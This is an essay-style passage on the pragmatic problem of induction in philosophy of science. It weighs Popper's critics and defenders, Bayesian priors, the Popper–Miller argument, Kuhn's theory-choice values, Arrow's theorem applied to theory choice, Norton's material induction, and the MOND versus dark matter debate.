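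It is less effective against Lakatos, who offers a conjecture, and Popper could hardly reject a conjecture for being unproved. But Lakatos's principle gives the engineer too little help. One theory may be closer to the truth than another overall and still be wrong about a particular beam. The engineer could also conjecture that theories which do well by Popper's rules are closer to the truth until midnight and farther from it afterwards. The evidence so far fits this conjecture as well as it fits Lakatos's.

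Salmon suspects that Popper was relying on such a principle all along, because Popper says that a realist necessarily believes in regularities. But a general belief in regularities doesn't pick out a formula, since the midnight formula describes a regularity too, though a strange one. Miller makes a similar point about learning from experience when he says that someone who expects some regularity still has to guess which one.

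### Comparing strategies over all of history

Worrall (1989), in *Why both Popper and Watkins fail to solve the problem of induction*, describes the judgements that a solution to the problem has to explain. Someone who wants to build a bridge that will stand up tomorrow should assume that the low-level generalisations scientists now accept will continue to hold. We would call it irrational to claim, without evidence, that falling bodies will soon start to accelerate with the cube of the time, and "criminally irresponsible" to encourage passengers to board an aeroplane built on that supposition. If Hume is right, what are these very firm judgements based on?

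In the 1980s Watkins offered a new answer that compares strategies instead of individual theories. One strategy is to act on the better corroborated theory, and the opposite strategy is to act on the worse corroborated one. He argued that people can use evidence, without induction, to prefer the principle that the first strategy is more successful over the whole of human history. He rejected the alternative principles that the opposite strategy is more successful over the same period and that it is more successful in the future.

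Greg Bamford criticises both parts of this argument in *Watkins and the pragmatic problem of induction* (1989). Rejecting the first alternative is beside the point, because nobody has to act in the past. Suppose the better corroborated theory gave the right advice on 900 of the first 1,000 occasions, and its rival on the other 100. The rival could then be right on all of the next 500 occasions and still trail 900 to 600 overall. So a strategy could have the better record over all of history and still be useless from now on. Only the second alternative matters to the engineer, and Bamford says that Watkins needs induction to reject it.

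Worrall thinks that any solution on Popper's terms will meet the same obstacle. He points out in a survey chapter (*Philosophy of Science*) that it is logically possible for theories that did relatively badly in past tests to do better in future ones. To rely on a theory's test record when designing a bridge, we need some reason to think the record reflects how close the theory is to the truth, or at least how well it will perform. Popper refused to make this inductive assumption.

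### Miller: theories rule plans out

David Miller thinks that Popper created a problem for himself by calling theories a "basis for action". Miller (2023), in *Putting Science to Work*, argues that engineers can't derive a plan from a theory. A scientific law typically allows us to infer effects from causes. For example, the standard formula implies that a given beam, lying flat, will break under a load of 6 tonnes. But engineers start from the effect they want, such as a machine that stays up, and they can't deduce a design from that. They have to think of a design first, and can then use the theory to find out whether it will fail.

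A theory isn't necessary even for this. A builder could lay the beam flat, pile 6 tonnes of sandbags on it and watch what happens. Miller says theories became important in technology because direct trials grew more expensive and more dangerous. This fits his account well, since the theory saves the engineer a trial but doesn't supply the design.

It doesn't remove the dilemma, however. Laying the beam flat is a bad plan by the standard formula, and standing it on edge is a bad plan by the midnight formula. An engineer who takes both criticisms seriously can't use the beam at all. The engineer might instead order a beam 20 centimetres square. It takes a third more wood, but both formulas give it a breaking load of 8 tonnes, because they agree whenever breadth equals depth. But under a third formula, all beams might lose half their strength at midnight, which would leave the square beam with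 a breaking load of 4 tonnes, and under a fourth they might lose all of it. No plan survives criticism from every unrefuted formula, so the engineer has to decide which formulas to use as criticism, and Salmon can again ask for the reason.

In *Salmon on rational prediction*, a defence of Popper, a reader asks Forrester why someone on an upper floor should take the lift rather than jump out of the window. Forrester answers that, according to an unrefuted theory, jumping may hurt you. He says the idea that you won't get hurt is refuted because it contradicts this theory. But each contradicts the other, so anyone who started from the idea that jumping is harmless could refute the theory in the same way.

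Forrester also says that theories that haven't passed tests face an unanswered criticism. The midnight formula certainly does, since nobody has explained why the strength of wood should change at midnight. Deutsch would reject the formula for this reason. But he doesn't claim that rejecting bad explanations makes true predictions more probable, so the criticism still doesn't give the engineer what Salmon asked for.

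Miller admits that his account has gaps. In his lecture *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, Miller (2007) considers someone with a headache who can take either aspirin, which has been thoroughly tested, or macaroons made with mackerel and marmalade, which haven't. He says that critical rationalism doesn't suggest rejecting either one, but he suspects that what we know about biochemistry rules out the macaroons as a cure. This is plausible, but it helps only if we may use current biochemistry to criticise claims about what the macaroons will do in the future.

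Miller finds the choice no easier when people have tested both remedies. Suppose that aspirin clears 99% of headaches and macaroons clear 2%. Today's headache may be one of the 2%, so it is not clear why choosing the macaroons would be irrational. Miller tentatively answers by comparing the choice to buying insurance. A traveller who insures a suitcase will get compensation if it goes missing, and can therefore plan as if it will arrive. One could also insure against its safe arrival, but this would cost far more, since most suitcases do arrive. A prudent traveller who wants to plan cheaply will therefore assume the more frequent outcome.

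Miller has grave doubts about this argument and asked his audience to explain what was wrong with it. One problem is that the insurer sets the price by assuming that suitcases will go missing about as often as they have in the past. The traveller avoids making an inductive prediction only because the insurer has made one. Miller later concedes, in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014), that Popper's approach has no extensively developed account of decisions under uncertainty and risk. He calls this perhaps the most difficult question the approach faces.

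### Frederick: permission to do either

Danny Frederick, in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, argues that Popper's practical advice contradicts his own solution to the problem of induction:

1. Popper encourages scientists to try to refute even the best-tested theory.
2. To do so, they have to try to bring about something that is impossible according to the theory. They are therefore not acting as if it were true.
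3. This is rational, because knowledge grows through such attempts.
4. But Popper also holds that reason requires people to act on the best-tested theory.
5. People can't be free to act against a theory if reason requires them to act on it.

Frederick would give up the fourth claim. He thinks the requirement makes sense only if the best-tested theory will go on succeeding, which is an inductive assumption. On his view, reason permits people to act on the best-tested theory, because it may be true, and also to act against it, because it may be false. He adds that this doesn't oblige anyone to be reckless, since a person who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies can try many ways other than jumping out of a tenth-storey window.

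His historical examples are Galileo, who built a telescope although Kepler's optics ruled it out, and Edison, who made an electric light that scientists unanimously thought impossible. Neither is very convincing. Dutch opticians had already made telescopes when Galileo built his, so he had good evidence that it could be done. Edison refuted an expert opinion, which isn't the same as a well-tested theory.

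The contradiction also looks avoidable. Popper could encourage people to test a theory and still tell them to build with it if he said that the right theory to act on depends on the purpose of the action. An engineer who wants to test the standard formula may lay a beam flat in an empty yard and load it until it breaks, but one who wants to keep a machine up should follow the formula. Even the engineer running the test would use well-tested theories to decide how far back the spectators should stand.

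But Frederick is right that the restricted rule needs some support. Someone who wants the machine to stay up needs a reason to follow the standard formula, and Popper can't answer that it will probably go on working. Frederick's own position avoids the question but has a serious drawback. If reason permits either choice, an engineer who lays the beam flat over a crowded workshop hasn't done anything irrational. Frederick might say that this engineer is wrong to endanger other people. But according to the midnight formula, standing the beam on edge is what endangers them, so the moral objection depends on choosing a formula first.

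Frederick thinks that philosophers who share Worrall's worries are demanding theories they know they can rely on, and that they are deluding themselves if they think they can have such theories. This is a good reply to anyone who wants certainty, but Salmon explicitly asked for less than certainty.

### What each position gives up

All these philosophers would stand the beam on edge themselves. They differ about whether reason favours doing so:

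| Position | What it implies for the engineer | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lakatos and Zahar: adopt an inductive principle | There is a reason to expect the beam to hold on edge | Popper's claim that science needs no induction |
| Popper and Watkins: prefer the best-tested theory without relying on it | Standing it on edge is rational, though there is no good reason to expect success | An explanation of why this preference helps to keep the machine up |
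| Miller: use theories only to criticise plans | Reject any plan that fails under criticism | A reason to criticise plans with one unrefuted formula rather than another |
| Frederick: reason permits acting on the theory or against it | Either way up is permissible | The judgement that laying it flat would be irrational |

Adopting an inductive principle is consistent, and so are Miller's and Frederick's positions. Whether Popper's is consistent depends on what he means by "rational". If a rational choice is one that follows the result of a critical discussion, he doesn't contradict himself, but he has only told the engineer which choice is called rational. If he means that the choice gives the engineer a better prospect of success, he is treating past tests as a guide to the future, which he says they can't be.

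Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist ‘Induction’*, similarly concludes that critical rationalists either don't solve the problem of induction, as with Miller, or accept a version of induction after all, as Musgrave does when he argues that it is reasonable to believe the best-tested theory. Schramm traces this to the way Popper restated Hume's problem. Hume asked whether a person who knows some particular facts can reasonably believe a general claim, while Popper asked what logically follows from what, and Schramm says nobody disputed the answer to Popper's question. The engineer wants an answer to Hume's question, because both formulas are consistent with every test but only one can be correct for the beam.

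None of this shows that inductivists can answer it. The reader who asked Forrester about the lift also pointed out that Salmon's criticism of Popper could succeed even if induction were worse. An inductivist can tell the engineer that the record of past tests is a reason to trust the standard formula tomorrow. But if the engineer asks why, the inductivist still has to answer Hume's problem of induction.

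## Do other accounts of theory choice settle more?

Popper can't tell the engineer that the standard formula for beams will probably hold tomorrow. Rival accounts of theory choice might support that claim by adding something to the tests. Bayesians add prior probabilities, Kuhn adds values that scientists share, and Norton adds facts about the subject being studied. Anyone who disputes the resulting choice will want to know why the addition should be trusted.

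### Prior probabilities

For a Bayesian, the odds between two theories *h*₁ and *h*₂ after some evidence *e* are

p(*h*₁|*e*)/p(*h*₂|*e*) = [p(*e*|*h*₁)/p(*e*|*h*₂)] × [p(*h*₁)/p(*h*₂)].

The first bracket holds the likelihood ratio, and the second holds the prior odds, which a person brings to the evidence.

Suppose two archaeologists, Anna and Ben, want to know why people abandoned an ancient town. One theory is war and the other is drought. They find a layer of ash, which both agree is four times as probable if there was a war as if there was a drought. Later they find a heap of arrowheads and agree on the same ratio for it, whatever caused the ash.

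| Odds of war to drought | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before digging | 1 to 2 | 1 to 10 |
| After the ash | 2 to 1 | 4 to 10 |
| After the arrowheads | 8 to 1 | 16 to 10 |

After considering the ash, Anna prefers the war theory and Ben still prefers drought. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and the ash refutes neither theory. They agree once they also consider the arrowheads. Bayesians often point out that enough evidence will outweigh different priors in this way.

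Evidence changes the odds between two theories only if they give it different probabilities. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) show in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* that when both theories imply the evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same. Popper called this result "shattering". In a version of his example, one theory is that all swans are white, and the other is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are white. If people look only in Raleigh, seeing a million white swans will not change anyone's ranking of the two theories.

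Ornithologists can observe birds outside Raleigh, but the engineer can't test before midnight how a beam will behave after it. Each past test raised the probabilities of the standard formula and the midnight formula by the same factor. So a Bayesian engineer who expects the beam to hold on edge expects this because the standard formula had the higher prior probability.

Popper's other example was the choice in 1917 between Newton's theory and Einstein's, which he thought fitted the evidence equally well at the time. That is doubtful, because Einstein's theory had by then explained Mercury's orbit without any adjustment. But the general point doesn't depend on this example, since a critic can always construct a rival that fits the evidence equally well.

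So Bayesians must rely on priors where Popper relied on content and unifying ideas. Many Bayesians demand only that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. An engineer who starts out 1,000 to 1 in favour of the midnight formula meets that demand, and will lay the beam flat. Other Bayesians look for a standard prior for cases where people have no information, as Jeffreys did with his simplicity postulate. Martin and colleagues quote the statistician Bradley Efron, who in 2013 called this "the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference".

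Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, argues that Bayesians lose nothing by adding probabilities, because they can explain anything that Popper's method can. They can keep Popper's rule as a special case, by rejecting a theory that gives the observed evidence a probability of zero, and they can also say how far weaker evidence counts for or against a theory. This seems right about refutation, and Popper himself prefers scientific theories that make more claims. But an account that makes more claims can also be wrong in more ways. Two followers of Popper who disagree about drought and war can keep digging for evidence, whereas Bayesians must also say whether Anna's starting odds were better than Ben's.

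### The Popper–Miller argument

Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, went further and denied that a rise in probability is ever inductive support. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any hypothesis *h* is equivalent to two statements taken together, "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not *e*".
2. The change in the probability of *h* is the sum of the changes in the probabilities of these two statements.
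3. The evidence *e* implies "*h* or *e*", so learning *e* raises the probability of that statement to 1. This is a matter of deduction.
4. "*h* or not *e*" is the least that one has to add to *e* to get *h*. Popper and Miller therefore take it to be the part of *h* that goes beyond the evidence.
5. When people learn *e*, the probability of this part changes by −[1 − p(*e*)][1 − p(*h*|*e*)], which is never above zero.
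6. So the evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond it, and normally counts against it.

*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) illustrates the set-up with a coin that may have heads on both sides. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be two-headed or fair, and the first toss lands heads.

| Statement | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
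|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is two-headed | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| The coin is two-headed or the first toss lands heads | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| The coin is two-headed or the first toss lands tails | 0.75 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| The second toss lands heads | 0.75 | 0.83 | +0.08 |

The figures in the second and third rows add up to the rise in the first, as stated in the argument. The third statement becomes less probable because the toss has ruled out one of the two ways it could have been true.

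The standard reply disputes step 4. "The second toss lands heads" follows from the hypothesis that the coin is two-headed, and it goes beyond a report of the first toss. But it doesn't follow from "the coin is two-headed or the first toss lands tails" unless we add the evidence that the first toss landed heads, since a fair coin might land tails twice. Popper and Miller's "part that goes beyond the evidence" therefore leaves out the predictions that people want from induction, and the last row shows that such a prediction can become more probable. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* makes this criticism and quotes two philosophers of science who say that step 4 "has been almost uniformly rejected".

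Popper and Miller answered that critics had found no case of positive support between deductively independent statements, meaning statements with no informative consequence in common. The statements about the two tosses do share one, because heads on either toss implies "at least one of the two tosses lands heads". But any two statements *a* and *b* both imply "*a* or *b*", which is informative unless at least one of *a* and *b* must be true. *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* concludes that nobody can sensibly restrict induction to statements with no deductive connection. That definition would rule out induction before any probabilities were calculated.

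Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, criticises step 3 instead. He gives two examples in which *e* stands in the same logical relations to *h* and lowers the probability of "*h* or not *e*" by 0.2. In the first, the probability of "*h* or *e*" rises by 0.3, so the probability of *h* rises by 0.1 overall. In the second, "*h* or *e*" rises by only 0.1, so *h* falls by 0.1. Deduction can't account for the difference, because *e* implies "*h* or *e*" in both examples. The size of the rise depends on how probable "*h* or *e*" was beforehand.

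The critics are right that the proof fails, but they haven't answered Hume. A person might think the coin is either fair or rigged to land heads first and tails second, and give each possibility a probability of 0.5. For this person, heads on the first toss lowers the probability of heads on the second from 0.25 to about 0.17. The same rules of probability can therefore make the second toss more or less likely to match the first, depending on which coins a person thought likely beforehand, and that view has to come from somewhere other than the rules.

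### The negation of an explanation

Deutsch makes a different objection, that whatever quantity science tries to maximise can't be a probability. In *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science* he supposes that the theory that nuclear fusion powers the Sun has an amount *q* of this quantity. If the quantity were a probability, the theory's negation would have 1 − *q*. But the negation, that fusion doesn't power the Sun, has none, because it explains nothing. Deutsch adds that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet physicists who know both understand a good deal about the world.

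This refutes the view that probability measures how good a theory is, but a Bayesian doesn't have to hold that view. A Bayesian can say that the fusion theory has a probability of 0.99, that its negation has 0.01, and that only the fusion theory is worth teaching. An engineer would then use probability to decide whether to rely on a theory, and its explanatory value would be a separate question. A Bayesian can also give a high probability to the claim that quantum theory and relativity are each accurate within a certain range. An engineer may need only that claim, even though it isn't an explanation.

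The objection has more force against calculating a theory's probability than against calculating its odds against a named rival. To work out a theory's probability, one needs to know how probable the evidence is if the theory is false. In 1890, astronomers could compare the theory that the Sun burns like coal with the theory that it shrinks under its own weight and heats up as it shrinks. But nobody could calculate how probable the evidence was if both theories were false, because the alternative was just "something else". Both did turn out to be false. The odds between them were still useful, but they couldn't show that either theory was probable. This is another form of van Fraassen's worry about a bad lot.

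### Kuhn's five values

Kuhn thought that scientists do share standards, and that the standards don't dictate a choice. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five characteristics of a good theory:

- **Accuracy.** Its consequences agree with the results of experiments and observations.
- **Consistency.** It contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
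- **Scope.** It applies well beyond the observations that it was first meant to explain.
- **Simplicity.** It brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness.** It reveals new phenomena, or new relationships among known ones.

Some of these are close to Popper's own requirements, since scope resembles content and fruitfulness resembles success with new predictions. Kuhn argues that they are imprecise and that they conflict. Copernicus's Sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred one until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and why water pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in one sense, because he needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of the planets'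 movements, while Ptolemy needed two. But calculating a planet's position on a given date took about as much work with either system.

Even when scientists judge two theories by accuracy, each theory may be more accurate about different facts. The theory that burning things combine with oxygen accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older theory, that they give off a substance called phlogiston, had hardly dealt with these weights, but it could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist had to decide which of these facts mattered more. Kuhn says that chemists could and did disagree about that without violating any shared standard.

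Critics unfairly accused Kuhn of reducing theory choice to "mob psychology". His five values give no reason to prefer a theory that does worse than its rival on all of them, and values that leave some choices open can still rule out many others. It is harder to see why these values are the right ones. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, calls them "epistemologically ungrounded", because Kuhn doesn't show that theories which have them are more likely to be true. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* adds that people may choose their values as they please, so the word "values" suggests a freedom that scientists don't have in judging evidence.

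Popper at least gives a reason for preferring scope and simplicity, which is that they make a theory easier to test. He would value consistency with accepted theories less, since he wants new theories to contradict old ones. In Copernicus's case, such consistency favoured the system astronomers later abandoned.

### Criteria as voters

Kuhn's claim was that scientists could weigh the five values in many acceptable ways. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, asks whether there is even one. He treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories from best to worst, and looks for a rule that turns these rankings into a single overall ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow had studied the same problem for real voters in 1951. Applied to theories, his four conditions are:

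1. The rule works whatever rankings the criteria give.
2. If every criterion puts theory A above theory B, so does the overall ranking.
3. The overall order of A and B depends only on how the criteria rank A against B, and not on where they put a further theory C.
4. No single criterion always gets its way.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions if there are three or more candidates.

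Combining criteria by majority vote, for example, can produce a cycle. Suppose three theories rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on simplicity, and C, A, B on scope. Then A ranks above B on two of the three criteria, B ranks above C on two, and C ranks above A on two, so no theory comes out best.

Awarding points avoids the circle but violates the third condition. Suppose a theory gets 2 points for each of Kuhn's five criteria on which it ranks first, 1 for each on which it ranks second and 0 for each on which it ranks last. If three criteria rank the theories A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, then A wins by 8 points to 7. If those two criteria instead rank them B, C, A, then B wins by 7 points to 6, although all five criteria still rank A and B in the same order as before. The winner changes only because C has moved above A on two criteria, even though C ranks below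 B on all five.

If Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theories, Kuhn was wrong to think that many rules for choosing between them are acceptable, because no rule meets all the conditions. But Arrow's theorem applies only to choices among at least three theories. With two, choosing the theory that does better on most of the five criteria meets all the conditions, as long as no criterion ranks them equally. Popper usually considers two theories at a time, and Deutsch thinks scientists are lucky to have even two good explanations. The theorem is therefore less of a problem for them, although comparing several theories in pairs can still produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

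Of the several ways out that philosophers have proposed, Okasha's is to give the rule more information, an idea he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A ranking shows that A is more accurate than B, but not by how much, or whether the gain makes up for a loss of simplicity. Bayesians have this information because their two criteria, the prior and the likelihood, are numbers, which they multiply to get an overall order. Statisticians who choose between models also put fit and simplicity on one scale. Hirotugu Akaike's rule takes the logarithm of the likelihood and subtracts 1 for every adjustable constant. Gideon Schwarz's rule instead subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations for each constant. With 1,000 observations that is about 3.5, so if an extra constant raises the logarithm of the likelihood by 2, Akaike's rule accepts the constant and Schwarz's rejects it. Both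 rules escape Arrow's theorem, but they give simplicity different weights and so can disagree in the way Kuhn described.

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to drop the first condition, that a rule must work for every conceivable combination of rankings. Voters may rank candidates in any order, but a criterion may allow only one ranking of theories. A straight line, for example, has fewer adjustable constants than a parabola whatever anyone observes. If the criteria can rank the actual theories in only a few ways, the condition isn't needed and Arrow's proof no longer applies.

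*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes replacing rankings with a set of verdicts shared by all the criteria. Boyer-Kassem (2026) also studies grades in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. If theory A earns a "good" for simplicity, it can keep that grade when theory C arrives. However, scientists would have to agree that a "good" for simplicity is worth as much as a "good" for accuracy, which is again a decision about weights.

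The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that a more nuanced view of what rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion and fits what Kuhn thought. One modest requirement would be never to choose a theory that does worse than an available rival on every criterion. This leaves many pairs of theories unranked, as Popper's comparisons of content do. Neither Popper nor Kuhn promised a complete ranking, and Arrow's theorem is a problem only for people who expect one.

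### Local facts

In Norton's material theory of induction, facts about each subject justify the inferences people make about it, so the theory needs no general rule. A chemist who melts one sample of pure lead at 327 degrees can expect other samples to melt at that temperature, because pure samples of an element have the same melting point. Someone who melts one candle can't draw the same conclusion about other candles, because wax is a mixture whose composition varies. The two inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why one is good and the other bad.

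Norton gives an example from Darwin. Pigeon breeders change their birds by choosing which ones reproduce, and Darwin inferred that scarcity in nature could change wild species in a similar way. Two facts justify this inference. Animals inherit traits, and a trait can affect an animal's survival whether or not anyone is breeding the animal.

Norton's account is an attractive description of how scientists argue, and it explains why a single observation is sometimes enough to support a general conclusion. But the facts that license such inferences are also general claims that need support. Norton answers that in a mature science each of these facts has its own evidence, and other facts license the inference from that evidence. The support forms a tangled network with no first principle, so he sees nowhere to ask Hume's question about induction as a whole.

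On Norton's account, the engineer's standard formula should hold tomorrow because the strength of wood depends on its fibres, and fibres don't change their properties at midnight. Physicists have evidence for that from the chemistry of cellulose, and evidence for the chemistry from elsewhere, but they collected all of it before tonight. Someone could write out a rival network of facts in which every licensing fact has "until midnight" attached, and its parts would support one another just as well. Norton can reply that no known fact licenses the extra words. That is true in his network, but no fact in the rival network licenses leaving them out. His theory helps people identify which local facts to argue about when they share most of their background knowledge, but it doesn't help against someone who alters all of that knowledge at once.

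### Can a method prescribe without describing?

Norton's case against Popper also rests on two reports that scientists wrote when critics were attacking their fields. One, published by the US National Academy of Sciences in 2008, defends the theory of evolution. It prominently features *Tiktaalik*, a fossil animal intermediate between fish and land vertebrates, whose discovery biologists had predicted. But Norton finds the word "prediction" only once in the chapter that sets out the evidence, in a passage about cosmology. According to the report, the evidence is so strong that scientists no longer question whether evolution has occurred.

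The other report is the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. It runs to nearly 2,400 pages and mentions Popper once. Its authors grade their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Where they can, they also give a likelihood from a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

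The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, calls it virtually certain that the upper ocean has warmed since the 1970s, and extremely likely that human influence is the main cause. These ratings look like the graded support that Popper said theories never receive.

Popper defends his method as a prescription, like the rules of chess, and not a description of what scientists do. Norton replies that scientists have known Popper's recommendation for decades, have almost all ignored it, and "do not seem to have suffered for their decision". That is a fair challenge, since a recommendation should offer some benefit to those who follow it. But the reports show how scientists present their conclusions to school boards and governments, not that they ignored Popper's recommendation. Scientists can test their theories severely and still describe the outcome as strong support.

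Some of the language can also be put in Popper's terms with little loss. The statement that scientists no longer question evolution could mean that the theory has survived its tests and has no good rival. Darwin wrote that a false theory could hardly explain so many kinds of facts so well. Deutsch could agree that the theory explains them well without inferring that it is true. Even the scale of likelihoods can be criticized from experience, because if only half of the findings called "very likely" held up, the term would clearly have been misused.

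The translation fails for forecasts. A government that asks how much the planet will warm if emissions continue wants a prediction, not a report on a theory's past performance. The panel gives one and expects governments to act on it, but Popper denies that a theory's record could ever justify such a prediction. The defence that he wasn't trying to describe science therefore answers the charge that he misdescribed it. It is weaker if part of the purpose of science is to advise people, because he is then recommending that scientists stop doing something people need. Norton has shown that scientists would have to give up a great deal to follow Popper strictly, but not that the panel's forecasts are justified in a way that would satisfy Hume.

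### Dark matter or a different law?

A current dispute in astronomy shows how much these standards can settle when no experiment has decided the matter. Stars far from the centre of a spiral galaxy move faster than Newton's law of gravity predicts if the galaxy contains only the matter astronomers can see. By that law, a star at distance *r* from a central mass *M* has a speed of √(*GM*/*r*), so a star four times as far out should move at half the speed, but the observed speeds hardly fall with distance.

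Most physicists keep the law and add unseen "dark matter", as Le Verrier added Neptune and then Vulcan. On this view, dark matter makes up about 85% of all matter. In 1983 the Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom changed the law instead, as Hall had tried to do for Mercury. In his theory, modified Newtonian dynamics or MOND, gravity departs from Newton's law where the acceleration it would produce is far below *a*₀, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. There the actual acceleration is the square root of Newton's value times *a*₀. For a star in a circular orbit this gives

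*v*²/*r* = √(*GMa*₀)/*r*, and therefore *v*⁴ = *GMa*₀.

The distance has dropped out of the formula, so the speed stays constant. The formula also links a galaxy's speed to its mass. A galaxy with 100 billion times the mass of the Sun should turn at about 200 kilometres per second, and one with sixteen times that mass should turn twice as fast.

Real galaxies follow this relation closely. In *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, Duerr and Wolf (2023) grant that MOND predicts the behaviour of galaxies better than the standard theory does. For example, bumps in a galaxy's visible light match bumps in its rotation speeds, which is surprising if most of its matter is invisible. MOND has done worse on larger scales. Evidence for dark matter also comes from the way gravity bends light and from the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and observations have ruled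 out several attempts to extend MOND to such cases.

Duerr and Wolf apply several philosophers' standards and find that none favours MOND:

- **Popper.** They judge most versions falsified. The main surviving version still comes out as inferior, though they credit research on MOND with drawing attention to real problems about galaxies.
- **Kuhn.** They reach an unfavourable verdict and object to loose talk of paradigms in the debate. On Kuhn's five values, accuracy favours different theories on different scales, while consistency with accepted physics favours dark matter.
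- **Lakatos.** They deny that his standards favour MOND as a research programme, despite its successful predictions about galaxies.

Their other main complaint is that MOND is ad hoc because it fits badly with the rest of physics. Copernicus's critics could have said the same about a moving Earth, so the poor fit is a reason for caution but doesn't refute MOND.

Defenders of MOND, such as the astrophysicist David Merritt, also appeal to Popper but reach the opposite verdict. The two sides apply similar rules to the same evidence and differ mainly about whether MOND's successful predictions for galaxies matter more than its failures elsewhere, which is Kuhn's problem of weights. A Bayesian could quantify the disagreement, but would need to know how probable the regularities seen in galaxies are if dark matter exists. That depends on how galaxies form, which astronomers are still working out.

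Newer evidence has not ended the dispute. In 2025 the LUX-ZEPLIN experiment reported finding no dark matter particles in 280 days of watching for collisions with liquid xenon. Supporters of dark matter can answer that the particles collide with ordinary matter too rarely for the experiment to detect. That revision is testable, but they can make another like it if the next experiment also finds nothing.

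Pairs of stars that orbit each other at great distances offer a more direct test. For two stars like the Sun, the acceleration falls to about *a*₀ when they are roughly 7,000 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun. Dark matter is too thinly spread to affect them, so on the standard theory they should obey Newton's law, while under MOND they should move up to about 20% faster. Since 2023, astronomers using data from the Gaia satellite have reported both results, and they still disagreed in 2025. Some of the pairs have a third star too faint to see, which also makes them move faster, so each team's result depends on how many such stars it assumes.
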